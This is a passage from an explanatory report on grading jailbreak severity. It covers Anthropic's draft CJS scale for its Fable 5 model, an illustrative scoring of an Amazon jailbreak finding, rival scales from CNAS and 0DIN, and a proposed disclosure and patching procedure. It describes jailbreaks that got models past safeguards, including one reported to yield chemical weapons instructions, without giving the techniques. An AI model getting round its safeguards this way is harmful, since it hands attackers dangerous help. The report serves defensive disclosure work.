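- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

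Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the result is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. They may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a dangerous new vulnerability, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another open weakness.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scores act like logarithms. That makes it more reasonable to add them, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the product should be zero however widely the technique spreads. Adding the scores wouldn't give that result, so the scale needs its special rule for zero capability gain.

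*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

#### Scoring the Amazon finding

These scores are illustrative. They use the draft's definitions and the public evidence, and neither Anthropic nor the government has endorsed them.

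| Axis | Evidence | Illustrative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities and produced one exploit | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moussouris says the questions were ones that normal defenders would ask | High |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but others could probably have found it | Unclear |

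The result is CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero. If discoverability affected the result, it would be hard to score, because Amazon's technique could arguably qualify for both the lowest and the highest score. Under the draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public.

The overall result depends heavily on the judgement that the capability gain is zero. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4, and a grader gave the exploit 1 for capability gain because it saved an attacker a little time. The other scores would then count. With 1 for breadth and 4 each for ease and discoverability, the total would be 10 out of 16. Two reasonable graders could therefore disagree slightly about one axis and reach very different levels.

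The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have helped attackers greatly by finding the flaw when no other tool could, but it would add nothing by finding it today, because every scanner detects it. Developers should therefore date their scores and rescore a confidential jailbreak if it leaks.

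#### Criticisms and alternatives

Resilient Cyber argues that the CJS scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, led to a similar problem. Many security teams used the score alone to decide what to fix, even though it didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. An operator can avoid that mistake by considering what its own model can access as well as the CJS level.

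CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks on four different axes: universality, depth, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how widely the technique could spread. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended agentic work. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale because serious cyberattacks usually take many steps.

Other scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the score to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to the range of subjects the technique works on, and 30% to the fidelity of the output. A technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, and works on two of three subjects with 80% fidelity, would score 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak could score 10 there and CJS-0 on Anthropic's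 scale.

Who grades a jailbreak may matter more than which formula they use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, welcome the CJS scale but object to developers grading their own jailbreaks, because admitting a serious one damages a company's reputation. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and they eventually want an outside clearinghouse to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has professional experience of the problem but may also have an interest in the solution. The Amazon case supports their argument, because the public evidence that the finding was minor comes mainly from Anthropic and an expert it chose to consult.

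### A procedure for the next report

The case suggests the following procedure for a developer that receives a report:

1. Confirm the bypass. Acknowledge the report, reproduce it on the same version, and check the logs to establish which model gave each answer. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of chemical weapons instructions, and received only an automated reply. Staff should also search stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If the harm could be severe, the developer should restrict the affected capability while staff investigate.
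2. Compare the result with available models. Give each model the same material and the same number of attempts, and save the outputs so that an outside expert can check them.
3. Score the severity using criteria written before the report arrived. Someone who doesn't answer to the team that built the safeguards should review the score.
4. Patch the weakness if the score justifies it. For a finding with no capability gain, the best response may be to record it and leave the classifier alone. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.
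5. Measure new false positives before the patch goes live, with separate figures for the users it is most likely to affect. After a cyber patch, these would include programmers and security staff.
6. Notify the people who need to act. The reporter should learn the outcome, and other developers should hear about techniques that work on their models. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. For a severe bypass, these warnings should go out as soon as the developer has confirmed it, without waiting for the patch.
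7. Retest with the original technique, variations on it and people who can adapt to the patch. Developers should keep the technique in their test set and run it again whenever they retrain the classifier or loosen its rules.

Reporters also need terms they can accept. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants can't disclose even a fixed jailbreak outside that programme without Anthropic's consent. This secrecy may keep dangerous details from attackers, but it can also stop a researcher from warning another company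 whose model has the same weakness.
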